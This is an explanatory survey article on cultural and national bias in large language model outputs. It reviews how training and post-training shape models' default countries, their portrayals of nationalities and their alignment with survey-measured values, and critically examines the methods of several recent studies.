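# Cultural and National Bias in Large Language Model Outputs

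## What cultural and national bias means in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people all over the world ask them about law, travel, food and politics. Their answers do not treat every country and culture alike. A question about taxes that names no country may get an answer about American taxes. A chatbot asked to judge a border clash may favor one of the two governments.

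*National bias* is a systematic difference in how a model treats countries, their governments or their people. *Cultural bias* is a systematic lean toward the values, customs or viewpoint of some cultures. Systematic means that the pattern appears across many questions, so a single odd answer doesn't count. Either pattern counts as bias only by comparison with a *baseline*, which is what the model should have done. People who choose different baselines can therefore disagree about whether the same answers are biased.

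Calling a model's behavior biased is a value judgment. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many of them called a behavior biased without explaining why it was harmful, or to whom. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some bias is desirable, since a model needs a culturally situated point of view to give fitting advice.

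### How developers build a model, and where a lean can enter

Developers begin by collecting text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual sources as mostly web pages, along with books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Many of the web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of pages. Few developers disclose the exact mixture, but it is public for Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Common Crawl supplied 85.3% of Dolma's tokens.

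In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then raters (people or other AI systems) compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

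A lean toward a country can enter at each of these steps, most obviously through the amount of text in each language. The web technology survey W3Techs (2026) puts English at 49.7% of websites whose language it can identify, with Spanish next at 6.1%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which uses a program that accounts for multilingual sites, gives a much lower figure for English, 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. The share depends heavily on the counting method, and neither figure describes training text, which developers filter. Still, Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive overrepresents English. According to Plum and colleagues, a model's training text will mention Christmas far more often than Diwali, and New York more often than Nairobi.

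Who wrote the training text also matters. Much of the English writing about a small country may come from foreigners, and much of the writing in another language may come from state media. Raters apply their own sense of a good answer, and Barolo lists the resulting pull toward their cultural norms among the known limits of post-training. The developer's rules also shape the model's answers by specifying what raters should reward and how the model should handle contested subjects.

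Researchers disagree about how much of a model's national bias comes from its pretraining text and how much from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese labs by asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented incident. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model toward China if the lab was Chinese and away from China if it was Western. Seven families is a small sample, all the models were small, and only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have preferences that their test doesn't detect.

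*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to that last possibility. On a measure where 0.5 means no preference between two cultural identities, its base models scored 0.51 to 0.55 and its post-trained models 0.60 to 0.74, which suggests that post-training strengthens a preference already present. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found that post-training increased the lean toward American answers in their tests but tended to even out the treatment of countries that share a language. There is good evidence that post-training changes bias a great deal, but it does not simply add bias.

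### The model and the chatbot

Researchers mostly test models through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. A model behind an API has usually been through post-training, so it is not a base model. The chatbot of the same name may add web search, memory of earlier conversations and a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's words. Anthropic's *System prompts* page, for example, says that the company's Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt that encourages factual and objective discussion, among other things, and that updates to it do not apply to the API.

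*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared results from identical prompts sent to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and chatbot interfaces between March and May 2026. Across nine tests, including one of social bias, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave slightly more consistent results. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not reveal exactly which model version answers in the chatbot, so differences between versions may explain part of the gap.

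The gap between the API and the chat window is far larger for some behaviors. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. An audit of national bias through an API describes what software developers get, and is indirect evidence of what the hundreds of millions of people who use the chat window get.

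### Four baselines for one answer

Suppose a user asks a model whether Denmark or Chad is safer, and the model answers "Denmark".

The answer is fine if judged by *accuracy*. Chad has suffered years of insurgent attacks around Lake Chad, Denmark has seen nothing comparable, and Denmark is safer in most ordinary senses of the word. By this baseline, a model would be biased if its errors formed a pattern. It might rate Chad as more dangerous than countries with worse records, or get basic facts wrong about African countries more often than about European ones.

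Under *equal treatment*, the answer counts as biased because it puts one country above the other. In its strict form, this baseline requires every country to come out on top equally often, which makes sense where no option is better than another but would be absurd for a question about safety. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) took 304 questions about food, family and leisure from BLEnD, an existing test of everyday cultural knowledge, and used a language model to reword them so that they name no country. Each question has four valid options, each from a different culture. With 12 cultures in the set, a model with no preference among them would give each about 8.3% of its choices. Averaged over six models, the United Kingdom got 18.2% and the United States 17.0%, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0% each. For the safety question, it is more useful to apply a looser form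 of the baseline, which requires the model to use the same criteria for both countries. If it cites crime figures for Denmark and only a general reputation for Chad, it has treated them unequally even though its conclusion is right.

A third standard is *a population's views*, as surveys record them. The tester must first choose the population, because samples of people in Copenhagen and in N'Djamena could easily split differently on the question, and a one-word answer cannot match both. A close match may also mean little. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Chinese model that was told to answer a ten-point survey question as various people from China, Slovakia and the United States would. It answered 7 for almost all of them, which is near the American average of 6.7 and the Slovak average of 6.4 but far from the Chinese average of 2.8. By this standard the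 model leans toward Americans and Slovaks, but a model that answered 7 regardless of whom it was told to represent would have produced the same result.

*Consistency across languages* requires a model to give the same answer whichever language the user writes in. Suppose users ask whether Denmark or Chad is safer. The model answers "Denmark" in English, but in French, an official language of Chad, it answers that it depends on the region and the kind of danger. Neither answer is false, but the difference counts as bias by this baseline because French speakers get a more guarded judgment than English speakers.

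So the same "Denmark" can be accurate, unequal and different in another language, all at once.

Giving every user the same answer can also be wrong, because the right answer to some questions depends on where the user is. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe a model that was asked in Spanish for the national emergency number and answered 911, which works in Mexico and the United States, but Spain's number is 112. A model also can't tell from language alone where a user lives. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions about matters such as taxes, pensions and labor rights, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. The legal system the models assumed depended on the language of the question, which is a reasonable guess for a Chinese speaker in Shanghai but a bad one for a Chinese speaker in Toronto. The paper recommends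 that models ask which country the user means or say which country the answer covers.

### Basic tools of measurement

Audits often use *paired prompts*, which are identical except for one feature, such as the country, so that any steady difference in the answers must come from that feature. In one story used by Bladon and Bent, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft after it strays over the border. They swapped the order of the countries, varied whether the one named first was the aggressor, and asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less so. A model with a real preference should name a different country in answer to each question. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed that check often enough to enter the main analysis, which suggests that audits that ask each question only one way can mislead.

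Their test was also a *forced choice*, so the model had to pick one of two countries and could not call them equal. Forced choice makes answers easy to count, but it records a slight preference the same way as a strong one. Models also tend to favor an option for its position in the list, so Arora and colleagues ran every question with the options in four different orders. Some models are very unlikely to give either permitted answer. One base model in Bladon and Bent's study gave the two a combined probability of 0.04%, so there was almost no basis for its apparent preference.

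Free-form answers avoid these problems, but someone has to read them. When there are thousands, researchers usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies or scores another model's text. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared 80 of their judge's decisions with human ones and found 92% agreement. They got very similar results when they repeated the work with a judge from another company. Agreement between two judges is limited evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same cultural mistakes. *JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark for this weakness, with 1,050 prompts and responses covering the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

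### What kind of harm

Measuring a model's bias does not show that it harms anyone. Blodgett and colleagues use a now-standard distinction between representational and allocative harm. *Representational harm* comes from portraying a group unfavorably, insultingly, or as if it did not exist. *Allocative harm* (they write "allocational") comes from unfairly withholding something, such as a job or a loan. A chatbot that only ever mentions Chad in connection with war does representational harm, even if each sentence is true. If a university uses the same model to score applications, and Chadians lose places because of it, the harm is allocative. Separate legal tests determine whether it is also direct or indirect discrimination.

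*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality of service to the list and treats allocative bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. That link is plausible, but researchers have assumed it more often than they have measured it. In the 2020 survey, 21% of the 146 papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Representational harm is also hard to measure. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does with words from the effect on people, and place the harm in the effect. If they are right, counting demeaning sentences is not enough to measure harm.

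Research on culture is similarly imprecise. Plum and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined "culture". Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and found that five gave no concrete definition of bias and only nine clearly explained why they considered the behavior wrong. Twelve were vague or silent about who the direct users were, and seven gave a specific example of how the bias could cause harm.

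Bhandari's larger complaint is that researchers can measure cultural bias without ever engaging the people who use the technology. The counts support this only indirectly, since they are based on whether a paper identified its users, not whether the researchers consulted them. According to Bhandari's summaries, at least two of the 20 papers, those on the test suites Global-MMLU and SEA-HELM, did involve participatory research, and SEA-HELM's was with native speakers of Southeast Asian languages. The sample is small, and one person chose and classified the papers. Bhandari also did not consult members of the cultures concerned, and lists this as a limitation of the review.

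## Which country a model has in mind when none is named

People often leave the country out of a question because the listener usually knows where they are. A model has to fill in the missing country. Its *default country* is the one it assumes, or picks when told to pick one. Studies published in the same month of 2026 reached different conclusions about which country that is, largely because they used different methods of asking.

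### Letting the model choose the place

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados asked eight models 1,320 short questions about culture. The set, called CROQ, has 20 questions on each of 66 subjects, from folklore to trade. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and stray place names. One question asks what values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to answer briefly about a place of its choice. The questions were translated into 23 other languages, so each model answered 31,680 in total.

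GPT-4o mini, one of the eight models tested, also served as the LLM judge and listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of its decisions by hand and found 98% correct. The checked decisions covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the judge's accuracy in the other 20 languages is unknown.

They used two summary measures. *Diversity* is the number of different countries or regions a model mentions. *Normalized entropy* describes how evenly the mentions are spread among those places. The paper defines it only in words, but the usual formula is

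*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ) / ln *n*

where *n* is the number of places mentioned and each *p* is one place's share of the mentions. A value of 1 means that every place gets an equal share, and a value near 0 means that almost all mentions go to one place.

Suppose one model mentions four countries 25 times each, so its diversity is 4 and its entropy is 1. Another model mentions Japan 86 times and seven other countries twice each. Its diversity is 8 because it names twice as many countries, but its entropy is 0.677 / 2.079, or about 0.33, because its mentions are far more lopsided.

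Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of references were to countries where the question's language is official. Choosing such a country is a sensible guess about the user, and the references to other countries are more revealing. The table gives the number of references to Japan and the United States, excluding questions in each country's own official language.

| Model | Countries where the language is official | Japan | United States |
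|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan leads in five of the eight models and the United States in two, and the two countries are tied in Gemini. The paper states at one point that Japan leads in six, which is true only if the tie is counted for Japan.

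"All LLMs" in the title is too strong for another reason. Nearly half of Japan's references came from questions in English, Chinese and Russian. Of the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan got more references than the United States in 11 and fewer in the other 11. But Japan led even in English, the main language of the United States, with 2,893 references against 2,028 for the United States.

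The results also varied by subject. The United States came ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, Japan dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history, and South Korea came third on media and entertainment. These results mean that Japan comes up often as an example, not that a model ranks Japan above other countries or expresses Japanese values.

Models also mentioned a wider range of places in languages with more text online. Answers in English mentioned 157 different places on average, compared with 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, diversity had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, where 1 would be a perfect match. The amount of training text is a plausible cause, but a correlation over 24 languages can't establish it.

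### When the lean appears in training

To find out where the lean comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, in English only. After post-training, the models' answers covered more places (average diversity rose from 116 to 149) but were concentrated more heavily on a few of them (average entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65). The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose entropy rose slightly.

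The paper describes this as a sharp turn toward both the United States and Japan, but its counts support the turn toward Japan better. On average, references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 after post-training, and references to the United States from 299 to 343. But the base models failed to name a usable place for 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the post-trained models. Relative to the number of questions that did get a usable place, references to Japan rose from 14% to 26%, while references to the United States fell from 28% to 26%. In Qwen2.5 72B, references to the United States fell from 606 to 386. Post-training seems to have added a lean toward Japan to an existing lean toward the United States.

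The developer of the OLMo models also releases the versions produced by *supervised fine-tuning*, the first step of post-training, so its effect can be measured separately. In this step, a model trains on example responses. Most of the change came at this step. In OLMo 2 32B, references to Japan rose from 61 to 361 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 221 by the end of post-training. In the smaller OLMo 2 7B, references to the United States rose most, from 97 to 520.

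From this, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias first clearly appears after supervised fine-tuning, not in pre-training. There is good evidence that fine-tuning concentrates these models' answers. The evidence for the claim about pre-training is weaker, since several base models already clearly favored one country. The researchers also did not trace the change to particular fine-tuning examples, so the study can't show which ones are responsible.

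The results for the base and post-trained models are also not directly comparable, because their prompts differed. The prompt for the base models included worked examples, two of which chose a country. If a model repeated one of those countries, the researchers counted it as a non-answer. When they gave the post-trained OLMo models the same prompt, the lean toward Japan and the United States largely remained, so the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain the main result.

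### Japan or the United States?

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models default to the United States. They asked 32 models, in 12 languages, 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends or who the first president was. They did not tell the models to choose a country.

Their measure is the share of responses in the 11 languages other than English that contain the American answer, minus the share expected by coincidence, since some countries have the same voltage or drinking age as the United States. The American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%, a difference of 24 percentage points. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

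Models replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of responses, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of the constitution with the date 1787. In 17.5%, they gave the right local answer but added the American one unnecessarily. In another 8.7%, they favored the American option where several answers were valid for the language. Post-trained models list more answers per question than base models, and the models with the largest increase in answers also had the largest increase in American ones.

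The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mor-Lan and colleagues looked for only one foreign country's answer, the American one, so their test could not have detected a Japanese default.

The two studies also cover different subjects. CROQ is mostly about culture, though it also found the United States ahead of Japan on the economy. In the other study, the American excess was only 7 points on questions about leisure and culture, compared with roughly 23 to 30 points on questions about language and the state. The tasks differ too. Someone told to describe wedding customs anywhere in the world might well pick Japan, but would be unlikely to do so when asked for the emergency number. CROQ mostly measures which country a model picks as an example, while the other study mostly measures which country's facts it treats as those the user may need.

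The choice of options matters in the same way. The forced-choice test by Arora and colleagues did not include Japan. The United Kingdom and the United States were chosen most often, followed by China and South Korea, which each received slightly more than an equal share.

A model that limits its answers to countries where a language is spoken still has to choose among them. For French, Mor-Lan and colleagues found France overrepresented and Haiti, Congo and Mali underrepresented. For Spanish, the answers favored Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Countries with more speakers generally did better, but population explained less than half of the variation. Favoring large countries is reasonable if the aim is to guess where an unknown user lives, but it gives Honduran users the wrong answer more often than Mexican users.

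### Writing from inside and from outside

A model can write about the right country and still describe it as a visitor would. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models from 2023 or 2024, GPT-4o and four small open models, write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries. An LLM judge then decided whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider.

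In scripts set in the United States, the reporter was an outsider in 5% to 21% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 94% for Papua New Guinea. Other countries fell in between. The range for China was 42% to 52%, and in two models' scripts about India, the reporter was an outsider only about a fifth of the time. "Inclusion" and "individualism" were among the words most typical of the American scripts, while "tribes" and "headdresses" were among those most typical of the Papua New Guinea scripts.

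Wan and colleagues tested whether this happens because models know less about Papua New Guinea. They gave GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit, which didn't help in preliminary results. Instructions about fair interviewing, and rounds of criticism and rewriting, worked much better on their measures.

But those measures are based on equal treatment, so a model can do well on them by writing as an outsider for every country. With the most elaborate method, GPT-4o's outsider share rose from 0% to 80% for the United States and from 81% to 98% for Papua New Guinea. The gap shrank, but even fewer of the interviews for Papua New Guinea were written from a local point of view.

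In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 500,000 very short stories about Americans written by five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Many of the prompts set up an unequal relationship, such as doctor and patient. In those stories, the models gave a foreign nationality to 8,919 characters in the weaker position and only 145 in the stronger one.

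Much of that imbalance comes from the prompts, which described the stronger character as American and left the other's nationality open. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second study with GPT-4.1 Nano, giving the stronger role to people from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave another character a different nationality, always in the weaker role. The stronger character was American in 21 of these stories, more than any other nationality, and Dutch, the next most common, in six. This is consistent with an American lead making the pattern more likely, but 21 stories from one small model are weak evidence.

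The differences among the foreign characters in the first study are the more convincing result, because the wording of the prompts can't explain them. Nearly all of these characters were in the weaker role, but the role varied by country. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were new employees mentored by an American software developer in 59% of their appearances. Those from a group of countries including Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were patients of an American doctor in 58% of theirs. Characters from countries such as France, Japan and Brazil had a wider range of parts, mostly as friends or romantic partners.

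### What models know about less documented cultures

Users can often correct a wrong default by naming their country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did more than 10% better when the prompt stated the cultural context than when the language was the only clue. These models therefore contained cultural knowledge that the language alone didn't bring out.

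Telling a model where the user is helps less for some places than for others. When Arora and colleagues added the user's location to their four-option questions, the six models picked that culture's option 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Adding that the user wanted something locally appropriate raised this range to 50% to 66%. Even then, the models missed the Northern Nigerian option 59% of the time and the Ethiopian one 52%. The gap between the most and least favored cultures grew in all six models, because the extra information helped most where the models already did well.

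The misses could reflect a lack of knowledge rather than the persistent preference that Arora and colleagues infer. The options carry no country labels, so a model that doesn't know what people in Kano eat for breakfast can't identify the right one, even if it has no such preference.

Tests of cultural knowledge show large gaps. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) collected everyday questions and answers from native speakers in more than 30 combinations of language and place. On short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 got 85% right for Singapore in English and 31% for Morocco in Arabic. Its score for Morocco was higher in English, at 43%, but for France it did better in French. Answers had to match one from local people almost exactly, so some of the Moroccan errors may be differences of wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study with a wider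 gap, 79% correct on everyday American culture and 12% on Ethiopian culture.

High scores can also be misleading. On *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), an image-based test about food, leading models scored 94% to 97% on standard multiple-choice questions but 38% to 56% when asked which sub-region a dish came from, even though both types of question had four options.

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models capture how cultures relate to one another. The fullest description of the study is *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. For each of nine subjects, such as food, religion and currency, the researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries. They recorded the probability that each model gave to every possible answer,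 then compared these probabilities between countries to see which countries the model treated as similar.

For each subject, one number counts the distinct patterns and another measures how much the countries have in common. Currency should show many patterns and little overlap, and religion should show a few large blocs. Food should show many patterns with a good deal of overlap, since neighboring countries share ingredients and dishes. All eight models instead treated food like currency, with little overlap between countries. Larger models did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion one.

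For a human comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They put convenience foods near the shared end, which the models got wrong, but they put national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency. The survey measured only expected variation, so it doesn't directly test whether people see cuisines as clustered. All the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and every test was in English.

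The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts how well models perform in practice. In 1,200 simulated conversations, six models recommended recipes to a user played by GPT-4o, which drew on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. According to MBZUAI, the Llama models, which had done well on the structural measure, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. Seven of the volunteers then rated a sample of the conversations. Their rankings broadly agreed with the automated ones, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on a single dish.

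## Whose values the answers express

Users also ask models about matters of value, such as whether to obey a parent or leave an unhappy marriage. An answer can assume the right country and still reflect the values of another. To find out whose values an answer resembles, researchers compare it with survey answers from people in different countries. Most use the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of people around the world answer the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, included 93,728 people in 64 countries.

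### From a survey question to a distance

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* applies the usual procedure to a single question, "How important is God in your life?", which people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers described a person to the model by country, sex, age group and education, and told it to reply with a number only. They asked the question 100 times for each of 63 such descriptions, or *personas*, with some randomness in the model's output so that the replies could vary. Then they compared the replies with those of real respondents who fit the same description.

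Comparing a model's average answer with a country's is the simplest method, but it can mislead. Suppose half of a country's respondents answer 1 and half answer 10, for an average of 5.5. Model A answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time, so its average is also 5.5, although nobody in the country gave either answer. Model B answers 2 half the time and 10 half the time. Its average of 6 makes it look worse, but its answers are much closer to what people said.

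The *Wasserstein distance* compares whole distributions. It measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the population's. Half of Model A's answers must move from 5 to 1 and the other half from 6 to 10, so the distance is 4 points. For Model B, half must move from 2 to 1 and the rest can stay, so the distance is 0.5. Dividing by 9, the longest possible move, gives 0.44 for A and 0.06 for B, where 0 is a perfect match. In symbols, the distance before dividing is

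*W* = |*F*(1) − *G*(1)| + |*F*(2) − *G*(2)| + … + |*F*(9) − *G*(9)|

where *F*(*k*) is the share of people who answer *k* or lower and *G*(*k*) is the same share for the model.

Real results can look much like Model A's. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 in 90% of its replies for that persona, and the distance was 0.365.

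If a model gives only one answer, its Wasserstein distance is the average gap between that answer and each respondent's. The median respondent's answer gives the smallest distance, but even that is above zero when people in a country disagree.

### The cultural map and cultural prompting

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential comparison. Its final version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The comparison uses ten survey questions on matters such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. Social scientists use answers to these questions to draw the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One of the map's two axes runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality.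 The other runs from traditional to secular values.

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", and repeated the questions with ten variants of that phrase (only one for GPT-3). They averaged the results, placed each model on the map and measured its straight-line distance to 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models all leaned toward self-expression but varied on the other axis, with no trend over time.

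Next, they tried *cultural prompting*, telling the model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The method brought answers closer to local values for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

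Models from other companies show the same pattern. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI and found them clustered in the same Western-leaning part of the map. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name to the prompt cut the average distance from 2.2–3.2, depending on the model, to 1.0–2.0. For four of the five models, software that rewrites the prompt and keeps whatever lowers the distance reduced it further, even for countries not used to choose the prompt.

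Newer models also respond to cultural prompting, but the effect depends on how the request is worded. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, and compared four ways of asking. The table shows how much each one reduced the distance between a model's answers and the survey's, starting from the model's answers to the plain question in English. That starting distance was 0.31 to 0.37. A negative number means that the answers moved further from the survey's.

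| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as a person from there | Predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely affected the match or made it worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model but Claude, so three of the four models seem to encode more about a country's opinions than their responses reflect when they answer as a person from it. The match improved mostly on religion, gender roles and work, and much less on trust in institutions and democracy. Gemini's best figure is somewhat less reliable because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer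 per question with a whole population's answers, so some distance would remain even with the best possible answers.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used ten personal dilemmas instead of a questionnaire, because few people give a chatbot a questionnaire and a model might answer one differently from how it advises a user. In one dilemma, a newly married user's husband and both families expect her to give up her career, but she doesn't want to and asks what she should do. Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for users from ten countries in an audit from April 2026.

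Two LLM judges scored each reply to a dilemma from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a World Values Survey question, converted each country's average answer to the same scale and subtracted it from the reply's score. Across 840 responses, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest on women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8). On whether to challenge a manager, the models advised more deference than the survey values implied (−0.26).

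For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the sentence "I am from" and the country's name, and in English with that sentence. The United States had only an English version with no country stated. The paper gives the number of languages as seven but lists nine. Comparing the two versions that state the country shows the effect of language, and comparing the two in the local language shows the effect of stating the country.

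Stating the country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, a shift toward collectivist advice. Changing the language made almost no difference to the average, which was 3.74 in the local language and 3.71 in English, partly because the models moved in opposite directions. In the local language, Claude was 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. With three models tested, neither shift is strong enough to rule out chance with much confidence.

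The gaps for individual countries are harder to interpret. The table averages the scores and survey values that the paper lists, with small differences due to rounding.

| Country | Advice score | Survey value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
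| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Nigerians and Japanese got similar advice, and about nine-tenths of the difference between their gaps comes from the survey values. Americans also got advice much more individualist than their own survey value, so the average lean of 0.76 toward individualism can't be read simply as American values imposed on everyone else.

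The survey values also have problems. Several are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the paper explains as a country's average falling at the end of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion placed the lowest and highest countries at the ends of the scale, in which case the values show only where a country stands relative to others and are not comparable with a judge's score. Some question numbers also don't match their labels. The paper uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but in the seventh wave's questionnaire that question is about respect for authority.

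The dilemmas also favor individualist scores. In most of them, the user has already stated a personal wish that the family opposes, so a model that simply supports its user will score as individualist. The judges knew each user's country, which may have affected the scores they gave.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese reversal to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society, but another explanation also fits the table. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle of the scale. If advice varies little between countries, the country with the most individualist survey value will show a negative gap even if the model's output reflects no stereotype about it. The audit gives good evidence that three widely used models favor personal choice in family matters, but much weaker evidence of how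 far their answers are from what people in each country think.

### Does fluency bring cultural fit?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model that handles a language well also expresses the values of the people who speak it. They tested nine models from Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT series in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts didn't name a country. An LLM judge marked each reply as for, against or neither, and the score was the share of for-or-against replies that were for. Seven replies for, one against and two neither would score 7/8, or 0.875. They then checked, across many topics, whether the positions with most support in the model's imagined surveys also had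 most support in the real one.

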